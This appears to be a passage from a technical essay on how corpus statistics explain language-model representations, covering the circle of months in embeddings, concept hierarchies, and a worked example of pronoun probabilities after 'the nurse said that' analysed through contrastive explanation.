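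where $d$ runs once round the year. The step uses the rule $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$. The sine terms cancel because $C$ is the same for $d$ months ahead as for $d$ months back. The same wave has come out, multiplied by the number in square brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. A sine wave with the same $k$ has the same eigenvalue. Most patterns therefore come in pairs of a cosine and a sine, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

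Four seasons are few enough to do by hand. Suppose that each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −0.6 with its opposite. (An entry of 1 means three times as often as chance, and −0.6 means a little over half as often.)

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Summer | −0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
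| Autumn | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The winter row is enough to find all four eigenvalues, except that the third pattern is zero in winter and needs the spring row:

| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 + 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 + 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 0.6 | 0.4 |

A model that can store only two numbers per season keeps the two patterns with eigenvalue 1.6. Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by √1.6 puts winter at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the table records only how often pairs of words occur together.

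For the twelve months, the slowest waves are the strongest because co-occurrence falls off smoothly as the interval between months grows. The first pair of waves gives the circle. The next pair completes two cycles a year and bends the circle into a saddle shape, like a Pringle.

### How well the symmetry holds

The symmetry replaces 66 separate facts, one for each pair of different months, with six, one for each interval. It is still a claim about text that needs checking. Karkada and colleagues found that it described English Wikipedia well. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the analysis on a much smaller, 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia and found that the average for each interval accounted for 87% of the variance between individual pairs.

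Some of the exceptions have obvious causes. The theory predicts that the years from 1700 to 2020 lie along an open, rippled curve, and they do. But the curve has kinks at the two world wars, which fill a disproportionate number of Wikipedia articles. "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb.

Whether the symmetry holds can also depend on the text. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to stars, which should lie on a sphere if their co-occurrence depends only on the angle between them in the sky. In the Wikipedia sample, the correlation between co-occurrence and closeness in the sky was 0.01, since words for stars and constellations mostly appear there in other senses. In four observing guides with 131,000 tokens in total, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. Storan and colleagues chose these four from 24 astronomy books because they passed this test, so the result shows only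 that some astronomy books have the pattern.

### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

So far, it seems that the circle depends on how often the months occur with one another. Karkada and colleagues tested this by simulating the removal of every sentence that mentions two months. In the table for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia, they set every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value expected by chance. They then calculated embeddings with 1,000 dimensions.

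The months' embeddings still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues removed the co-occurrences between months. (They left "May" out when they chose the angle from which to plot the circle.) The similarities between the embeddings even closely matched the removed co-occurrences.

An embedding model with as many dimensions as words can reproduce every entry in the table, including the zeros, but one with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words has to keep the patterns that many words share. Seasonal variation is one such pattern, since it affects other words as well as the months. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite.

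The seasons also illustrate this. We can set all 16 entries in the table to zero, then add the words "snow", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest". Each new word gets the entries that its season used to have, both with the four seasons and with the other new words. The strongest pair of patterns in this eight-word table has an eigenvalue of about 2.59 and puts the seasons back on a circle, with a radius of 0.60 instead of 0.89.

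Karkada and colleagues did the same with real words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of all twelve months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. The error shrank as they added more helper words, and it did so faster with seasonal words than with random ones.

### One hidden cause for many counts

They explain the result with a latent variable, the time of year. Let $t$ be the time of year to which a passage relates, and let $t_i$ be the time when word $i$ is most common. The model is

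$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big[1+g(t-t_i)\big]$$

where $g$ is a seasonal swing that averages zero over the year. Given the time of year, words occur independently of each other. Averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j)=P(i)\,P(j)\,\big[1+K(t_i-t_j)\big]$$

where $K$ is the average product of the two words' swings. The symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assumed at the start now follows from the model, because $K$ depends only on the interval between the two words' peaks.

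Suppose "ski" and "snow" are each twice as common as usual in winter, as common as usual in spring and autumn, and absent in summer. Multiplying their relative frequencies season by season and averaging gives (4 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4, or 1.5, so they occur together 50% more often than by chance. For "ski" and a summer word with the opposite profile, the average is (0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4, or 0.5, so they occur together half as often as by chance. Both patterns can arise without any sentence linking the words directly.

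The model also shows why the circle is so hard to remove. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the twelve months account for at most 144 entries in the table. If the seasonal vocabulary is large enough, changing those entries hardly affects the strongest patterns.

A researcher could have taken the obvious statistic, the months' co-occurrences, as a premise, derived the circle correctly, and wrongly expected it to disappear without them. This differs somewhat from Salmon's example of the man who takes birth control pills, because the months' co-occurrences could produce a circle on their own. But the rest of the vocabulary also produces it, and both depend on the season. The season, as the hidden cause, is also the simpler premise. A hundred seasonal words form 4,950 pairs, but the model needs only one date for each word and the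 shape of $g$.

The test is limited because deleting real sentences would also remove the other words in them, and because nobody trained a large language model on the altered text. However, Karkada and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers deleted sentences that contained both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". The embeddings still solved the analogy "king − man + woman = queen".

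### Trees of concepts

A similar derivation works for categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree, with "organism" above "animal" and "animal" above "bird". It shows that average co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance in this tree. From this, it proves that in an idealised tree where every branch splits in two, the strongest pattern varies only with a word's level. Among the remaining patterns, broad splits are stronger than the finer splits of the same kind beneath them.

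In their example, "organism" divides into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. With the decay rate they fitted to WordNet words, the pattern that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of about 2.7, and the patterns that separate flowers from trees and birds from fish have eigenvalues of 1.8. A model with limited capacity therefore learns the broad distinction first. The prediction held well above chance in word embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a Google language model.

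Other researchers had explained this type of geometry by its usefulness. If the direction for "bird" adds something at right angles to the direction for "animal", a model can switch from bird to fish without affecting whether it is describing an animal. Nava and Wyart's purely statistical embeddings have nearly the same right angles, and they conclude that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their evidence shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern. It does not rule out that usefulness plays a part when a large model learns it, so the claim that function does not drive the organisation goes too far.

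### From word embeddings to large models

The proofs cover word embeddings, which give a word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. For large models, the evidence is that the same shapes appear. Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months in Gemma 2 2B, and Storan and colleagues found the patterns predicted for a sphere in how five of seven large models represent stars. Storan and colleagues state that applying their theorems to these models rests on an empirical premise. Adler and colleagues found that their corpus mean field correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which suggests why the premise may hold.

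Large models also use context to adjust how they represent a word, which a fixed embedding cannot do. Given the single word "May", Gemma 2 2B places it off the circle in every layer. When "May" follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer. No theorem yet covers this effect. Co-occurrence may also not be the only source of such geometry. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) investigates when meaningful arrangements appear without it.

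Explaining the circle doesn't explain how a model calculates with months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six steps round the circle. They found the circle where the model reads "August", but not at the point in the middle of the network where it combines the two numbers. When they copied the relevant internal activity from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer "14", or sometimes "114". The same 28 units in one layer did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

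The statistics of the calendar therefore explain how this model arranges the months, but its method for adding them comes from elsewhere, presumably from text about numbers. Deriving a statistic explains only the parts of the behaviour that depend on that statistic.

### How far back to go

The season explains the month counts, but the season's effect on words also has an explanation. "Ski" appears with "December" because snow falls in the northern winter, and the tilt of the Earth's axis causes winter. Matolcsi's regress from "Barack Obama" to the Big Bang works the same way, passing through the 2008 election, the economic and political conditions behind the result, and the previous administration's decisions. Each step is a good explanation, but it adds a new premise that can itself be explained.

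Explaining a statistic by its cause can be worthwhile for two reasons. First, one cause may explain many statistics, as the season does and the election of 2008 mostly doesn't. Second, knowing the cause may help predict how the statistic would change in other text. Nobody could tell from counts of American text that Australian writers would connect December with beaches, but someone who knew that the month's associations come from the weather could predict it. For text of the same kind as the sample, the count is enough.

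Trying to explain the statistics themselves can also go wrong, as Matolcsi's example shows. A model's calculations may rely on the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without any theory connecting them. By most ordinary standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them. But finding theories that the model never learned could take arbitrarily more compute than training the model did.

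Including the theory in the explanation could also give a false account of the model. If gravity were a premise, the explanation would suggest that the model can work out what a dropped hammer does on the Moon, but a model with only two unconnected facts might be unable to do this.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, created a real case of this kind. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The true force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples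 of solar systems, including one that depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities produced the right law every time.

This test measures what the model carries over to a new task, so it can't rule out that the model uses something like gravity in its original predictions. Still, the test found no sign that the model had learned Newton's law, even though the law determined every position in the training data, much as the season influences the month counts. Correctly explaining where the data's statistics come from therefore doesn't guarantee a correct explanation of the model.

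The design of the model also matters. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that Vafa and colleagues' model represented space poorly because it treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens. Liu and colleagues gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training. The transformers that could use a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it, as Johannes Kepler did, while those that could use only the most recent positions developed internal representations of the forces. Knowing that the data came from Newton's laws would not have been enough to predict which of the two a given model would do.

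### Only what the model knows

ARC's usual answer to the regress, while Matolcsi was there, was that an explanation needs to include only as much about the world as the model has learned. For the months, this gives a sensible place to stop. The circle in Gemma's representations is evidence that the model has learned something about the time of year, so the explanation may refer to the season, but it can leave out the tilt of the Earth's axis unless the model uses that too. The limit should also keep down the compute an explanation needs, since the model learned everything with a fixed amount of compute. If a model uses a fact about the world to deceive people, the explanation can include that fact, because the model has learned it.

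It is less clear what counts as knowing. Vafa and colleagues' model could predict orbits but not forces. Llama-3.1-8B often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, yet when Feucht and colleagues copied its internal activity from such failures into an addition prompt, it gave the correct sum 63% of the time. The model had calculated 30 but failed to convert it to June. Whether it "knew" the answer depends on which stage of the calculation one means.

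Another objection is that a model's success can depend on things outside it. A model that solves problems by writing programs and running them in a Python interpreter succeeds partly because the interpreter works. If the model searches the internet, its success depends on what is online, and if it consults people, on human nature. The model's weights contain at most predictions about these things.

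Suppose the model writes a correct program 95% of the time and relies completely on the interpreter, but a fault makes the interpreter return a wrong result for one in five correct programs. The model's real success rate is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. An explanation restricted to what the model knows would give 95%. It would explain why the model should expect to succeed, if it has expectations at all, but not how often it does. ARC agreed that the explanation should account for the real rate, and Matolcsi never understood how to reconcile that with restricting it to what the model knows.

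ARC's 2026 plan is to learn whatever facts are needed to predict the model's loss. Those facts come from what really happens, not from the model's beliefs, so the limit becomes a minimum instead of a maximum. In the example, the wrong results would show up in the records, and a premise that the interpreter always works would predict them badly. The explanation could then arrive at 76% even though the model has no information about the fault. This seems to answer Matolcsi's objection for tools that behave as they did when ARC collected the records. Neither the model nor the explanation would account for a fault that appears later.

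An interpreter is a program, so researchers who have its code could include it in the system they are explaining. ARC proposes to do this with a chess opponent, but researchers can't do it with the internet or with people.

### A model without a corpus

For some models, the regress ends naturally. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without human games. The Alignment Research Center points out that, in principle, a short computer program and a random seed determine everything about it. The program contains the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, and the seed fixes every random choice.

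AlphaZero's training games have statistics, like a corpus, such as how often a particular opening occurs. These statistics may be irreducible if we are given only the finished weights. None of them is irreducible if the allowed facts include the rules, the algorithm and the seed, because anyone could repeat the training and count. GPT-2 has no equivalent, because a program that generated its training text from first principles would have to simulate the people who wrote it.

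But repeating the training takes as much computation as the first run and produces only a second copy of the network, which still has to be explained. The Alignment Research Center's tentative idea is to add a longer program that runs faster, then a still longer one that runs faster again, so that an estimator can use whichever fits its time limit. The center has not yet fully worked out a non-trivial example.

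Even for AlphaZero, the derivation covers only the games it plays against itself. When it plays against people, the share of games that begin with a particular opening depends partly on their choices, so someone has to find that share by counting games.

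## The three treatments applied to one case

In this invented case, a language model gives "she" a probability of 0.8 as the next word after "the nurse said that". In its training text, "she" followed that phrase 80% of the time. For simplicity, "he" is the only alternative and has the other 20%.

### The 80% as a given

Someone who takes the 80% as a premise can explain the output directly. If training came close to the lowest possible loss, the model's probability for "she" will be close to the 80% in the text.

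The loss on other text also follows, once someone supplies the new rate. The model's surprise is 0.32 bits when "she" comes next and 2.32 bits when "he" does. If "she" follows with frequency $q$, the average loss is

$$0.32q+2.32(1-q)=2.32-2q \text{ bits}$$

This gives 0.72 bits on the training text, 1.32 on text where "she" follows half the time, and 1.17 where it follows 57.5% of the time. Each prediction assumes that the model still gives "she" a probability of 0.8 in the new text. This is a separate claim about the model, which doesn't follow from the 80% frequency in the training text.

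A correct count can also fail to explain what a model does. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, whose developers released the training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. Each copy wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations from prompts that left out the worker's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female worker were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, and 3.14 times as high after the last stage. (From an even split, multiplying the odds by 2.31 would give about 70% women.) But the fine-tuning data had only a 7.7% surplus of female words, and its mentions of most of the 15 occupations were predominantly male.

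Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the surplus is too small to account for the shift. Part of the first jump may come from the prompts, since the base model got the opening of a story to continue and the later copies got an instruction. But the odds kept rising in the later stages, when the form of the prompt stayed the same.

### The 80% from a sample

A researcher who can't count the whole corpus might read 200 sentences that contain the phrase and find "she" in 160 of them. The standard error is

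$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{200}}\approx 0.028$$

so the true rate probably lies between about 0.745 and 0.855.

This uncertainty affects the claims that connect the model's output to the text, but not the output itself, which anyone can calculate from the weights and the prompt. The loss falls by 2 bits for each unit of $q$, so its standard error is twice that of $q$, and the estimate becomes 0.72 ± 0.057 bits. The claim that the model matches the text also becomes approximate. If the true rate were at either end of the range, the model's loss would be about 0.015 bits above the lowest possible loss. The sample therefore shows that the model is close to calibrated at this point, but not that the rate is exactly 80%.

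In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did something similar with real text. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from the training text of an earlier OLMo model, and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words. The base model's output followed the data closely but exaggerated the imbalance. On average, the occupations were 25 percentage points from an even split in the text and 35 points from one in the output.

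With samples that large, random error is far too small to explain a gap of 10 points. The scoring may explain some of it, because Thaler and colleagues discarded any response that contained both male and female words. Suppose every response has two gendered words, and each is female a quarter of the time, independently of the other. Then only 10% of the remaining responses would be female.

In the invented case, a sample of 20,000 sentences would reduce the standard error to 0.0028. The researcher would know the overall rate very precisely, but could still describe the text wrongly by treating every sentence as a draw at the same rate. This error would be a simple case of choosing the wrong family of distributions.

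### Two sources behind one rate

Suppose that 60% of the sentences with the phrase come from source A, where "she" follows 95% of the time. The other 40% come from source B, where it follows 57.5% of the time. The overall rate is then

$$0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.575=0.80$$

The source is a latent variable, like the season in the example of the monthly counts. The 80% is now derived from three other premises: the share of sentences that come from source A, the rate in source A, and the rate in source B.

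Two different models could have learned from this text. One learned only the total and gives "she" a probability of 0.8 everywhere. The other tracks the source. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe such a model with the example of a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Applied to the pronoun, their formula is

$$p(\text{she}\mid c)=\sum_f p(\text{she}\mid c,f)\,p(f\mid c)$$

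where $c$ is the text so far and $f$ is the source. The last factor is the probability of each source, given the text so far.

If the prompt is only "the nurse said that", it contains no clue to the source. Source A then has a probability of 60% and source B 40%, and the model gives "she" a probability of 0.8. If the preceding text is four times as likely to occur in source B as in source A, the probability of source B rises to 73% and that of "she" falls to 0.68. After a passage that could only come from source B, the probability of "she" is 0.575.

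Now suppose that people use both models on text from source B alone, with enough context to identify it. The table shows their average loss in bits at the pronoun:

| Text | Model that learned only the total | Model that tracks the source |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Source B | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Training mixture | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The premise that "she" follows 80% of the time is true for both models. Both give "she" a probability of 0.8 after the bare phrase and an average probability of 0.8 over the training text. A researcher who knows only these facts cannot tell the two models apart. The formula $2.32-2q$ predicts a loss of 1.17 bits on source B, which is right for the first model and 0.19 bits too high for the second.

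The loss on the training mixture could provide a warning. A model that ignores everything before the phrase can't get below 0.72 bits on that mixture, so a measured loss of 0.57 would show that the model was using something before the phrase, but not what it was using.

### Finding out which model it is

The direct test is to run the model on passages from each source that end in "the nurse said that". The first model gives "she" a probability of 0.8 after passages from either source, while the second gives it 0.95 after passages from source A and 0.575 after passages from source B.

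The researcher could have got the idea for this test from the 200 sampled sentences by noting the source of each. About 120 would have come from source A, with "she" in 114, and about 80 from source B, with "she" in 46. Although the total is still 160, the two rates differ by more than six standard errors. This shows that the text has two rates, but the researcher would have to examine the model's output or internal workings to find out whether the model uses them.

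Tests by source require that the sources can be told apart. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) describes a method for estimating a model's mixture of training sources from the text it generates. For a LLaMA model, the method's accuracy fell from 95% to 42% when the researchers treated C4 and Common Crawl, two very similar collections of web pages, as separate sources. If sources A and B were that similar, a model would also have few differences to use in tracking them.

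A researcher might also miss a source that nobody has thought to label. Studying the mechanism could help, because the model can track the source only if some part of the model carries information about the earlier text to the position where the pronoun is predicted. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this kind of analysis on a real pronoun. They split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter model into thousands of simple parts, then searched for the parts that mattered to one prediction.

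After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The search kept 150 parts, and the two largest contributions to "her" came by different routes. One seems to carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position. The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes pronouns such as "her" more likely. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the last part of the first route, the model's top prediction changed to "his".

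After "The prince lost", 95 of the 150 parts mattered again, but the route for femaleness did not appear. The main parts that appeared instead responded in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. This suggests that the model predicts "his" unless something contradicts it. Nobody could learn this from counts of "her" after "princess" and "his" after "prince".

The study also shows how easily a mechanism can look complete when it isn't. Six parts alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. To test whether the other parts were irrelevant, an optimiser adjusted how much of each one to leave in so as to lower that probability, which fell below 0.0005. Even with the 150 parts fixed in place, it fell to 0.443, so that account is also incomplete.

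Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call the six parts behaviourally faithful, because they produce the same output as the model, but not explanatorily faithful, because they don't follow the same internal steps. An explanation of the source-tracking model that uses only the 80% has a similar fault. It predicts the right output for the bare phrase but leaves out the step that identifies the source.

### What the question holds fixed

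Whether the source belongs in the explanation also depends on what someone is asking. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and defines the question by three things:

$$Q=\langle P_k, X, R\rangle$$

The topic $P_k$ is the fact to explain. The contrast class $X$ contains that fact and its alternatives, and the relevance relation $R$ determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. If someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, one answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If they ask why he ate the apple rather than refusing it, the answer is about his motives. The first question assumes that Adam ate some fruit, and the second assumes that the fruit was an apple.

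According to *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, the philosopher Alan Garfinkel developed the same idea independently in 1981. Garfinkel's example is the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than grocery shops, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Miller, who surveyed more than 250 papers on how people explain things to each other, found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative.

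In the pronoun case, someone who asks "Why 'she' rather than 'he'?" takes for granted that a pronoun comes next, and the 80% is a reasonable answer. Someone who asks "Why 'she' more often after 'nurse' than after 'surgeon'?" takes for granted everything the two phrases share, including how common "she" is in the text as a whole. A complete answer to that second question needs the rate after "surgeon" and a reason why the two rates differ, as well as the 80%.

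Researchers can apply the first kind of contrast to the model's calculations. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes a method that estimates how much each word of the prompt adds to the scores of two continuations, then subtracts one amount from the other. Suppose "that" raises the scores of "she" and "he" by 3 each, while "nurse" raises the score of "she" by 2 and that of "he" by 0.6. Then "that" contributes nothing to the difference between the scores, and "nurse" contributes 1.4, which is almost exactly the difference that gives "she" 80%. However, "that" matters a great deal in explaining why the model predicts a pronoun at all. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) extends contrastive explanation to speech by finding which parts of a recording lead a translation model to choose one gendered word over another.

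"She" can follow "nurse" more often than "surgeon" overall even if the two rates are equal within each source. Suppose they are equal, but only 10% of the sentences about surgeons come from source A. "She" then follows "surgeon" 61% of the time overall, compared with 80% for "nurse". Once we know the source, the choice between "nurse" and "surgeon" doesn't change how likely "she" is. Van Fraassen illustrates this relation, called screening off, with a university that admitted a lower proportion of women than of men. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women tended to apply to departments with higher rejection rates.

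### Can the questioner choose any background?

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that if the questioner's interests determine what counts as relevant, it seems anything could explain anything. They imagined someone who asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and counts only the influence of the stars as relevant. A true description of the planets' positions would then qualify as an explanation. Similarly, someone could declare the number of files in the training corpus relevant to the choice of "she".

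Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen's account has two levels. Accepted science determines which factors are relevant, and the questioner's interests only select among those. Astrology is irrelevant at the first level. The number of files is too, unless changing it would change the model's output.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes this reply for giving no guidance when scientists disagree about whether something explains a phenomenon. ARC and Matolcsi disagree in this way about "the model behaves nicely". But interests can determine the question without determining the answer. The encyclopedia's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* add that an explanation's apparent dependence on context can disappear once someone states the contrast. For the source-tracking model, the answer to "Why 0.575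 after this passage rather than 0.8 after the bare phrase?" involves the source, whatever the questioner hoped to hear. Stating the contrast also shows what the questioner has treated as background, so others can ask about it.

### The treatments side by side

| Treatment of the 80% | Prediction for source B alone | Cost | What it can hide | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken as given | 1.17 bits, if the model still gives 0.8 | One count | That the 80% is an average of two rates | Retraining on text with a different rate doesn't change the output |
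| Estimated from a sample | 1.17 ± 0.07 bits from 200 new sentences, if the model still gives 0.8 | Collecting text and analysing the model | Whatever the sample lacks or its description omits | New samples differ by more than the expected error |
| Explained by the sources | 1.17 bits if the model learned only the total, 0.98 if it tracks the source | Labels for the sources, and tests or analysis of the model | That the model may never have learned the difference | Both sources have the same rate, or a model said to track them gives the same output in both |

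The condition in the second row matters because the sample might record only the pronouns. If the researcher keeps the whole passages and computes the model's output on each, the same treatment predicts 0.98 bits for a model that tracks the source, even if nobody has labelled the sources.

Explaining the 80% by its sources is mainly worthwhile when the mixture may change or the model uses the context. In surprise accounting, for example, the extra premises must save more bits than they add. If the model learned only the total, it gives "she" a probability of 0.8 in both sources, so the extra premises save no bits in explaining its outputs. They would still help predict how often "she" follows the phrase in a new mixture, but someone would have to measure the 95% and the 57.5% by counting sentences.
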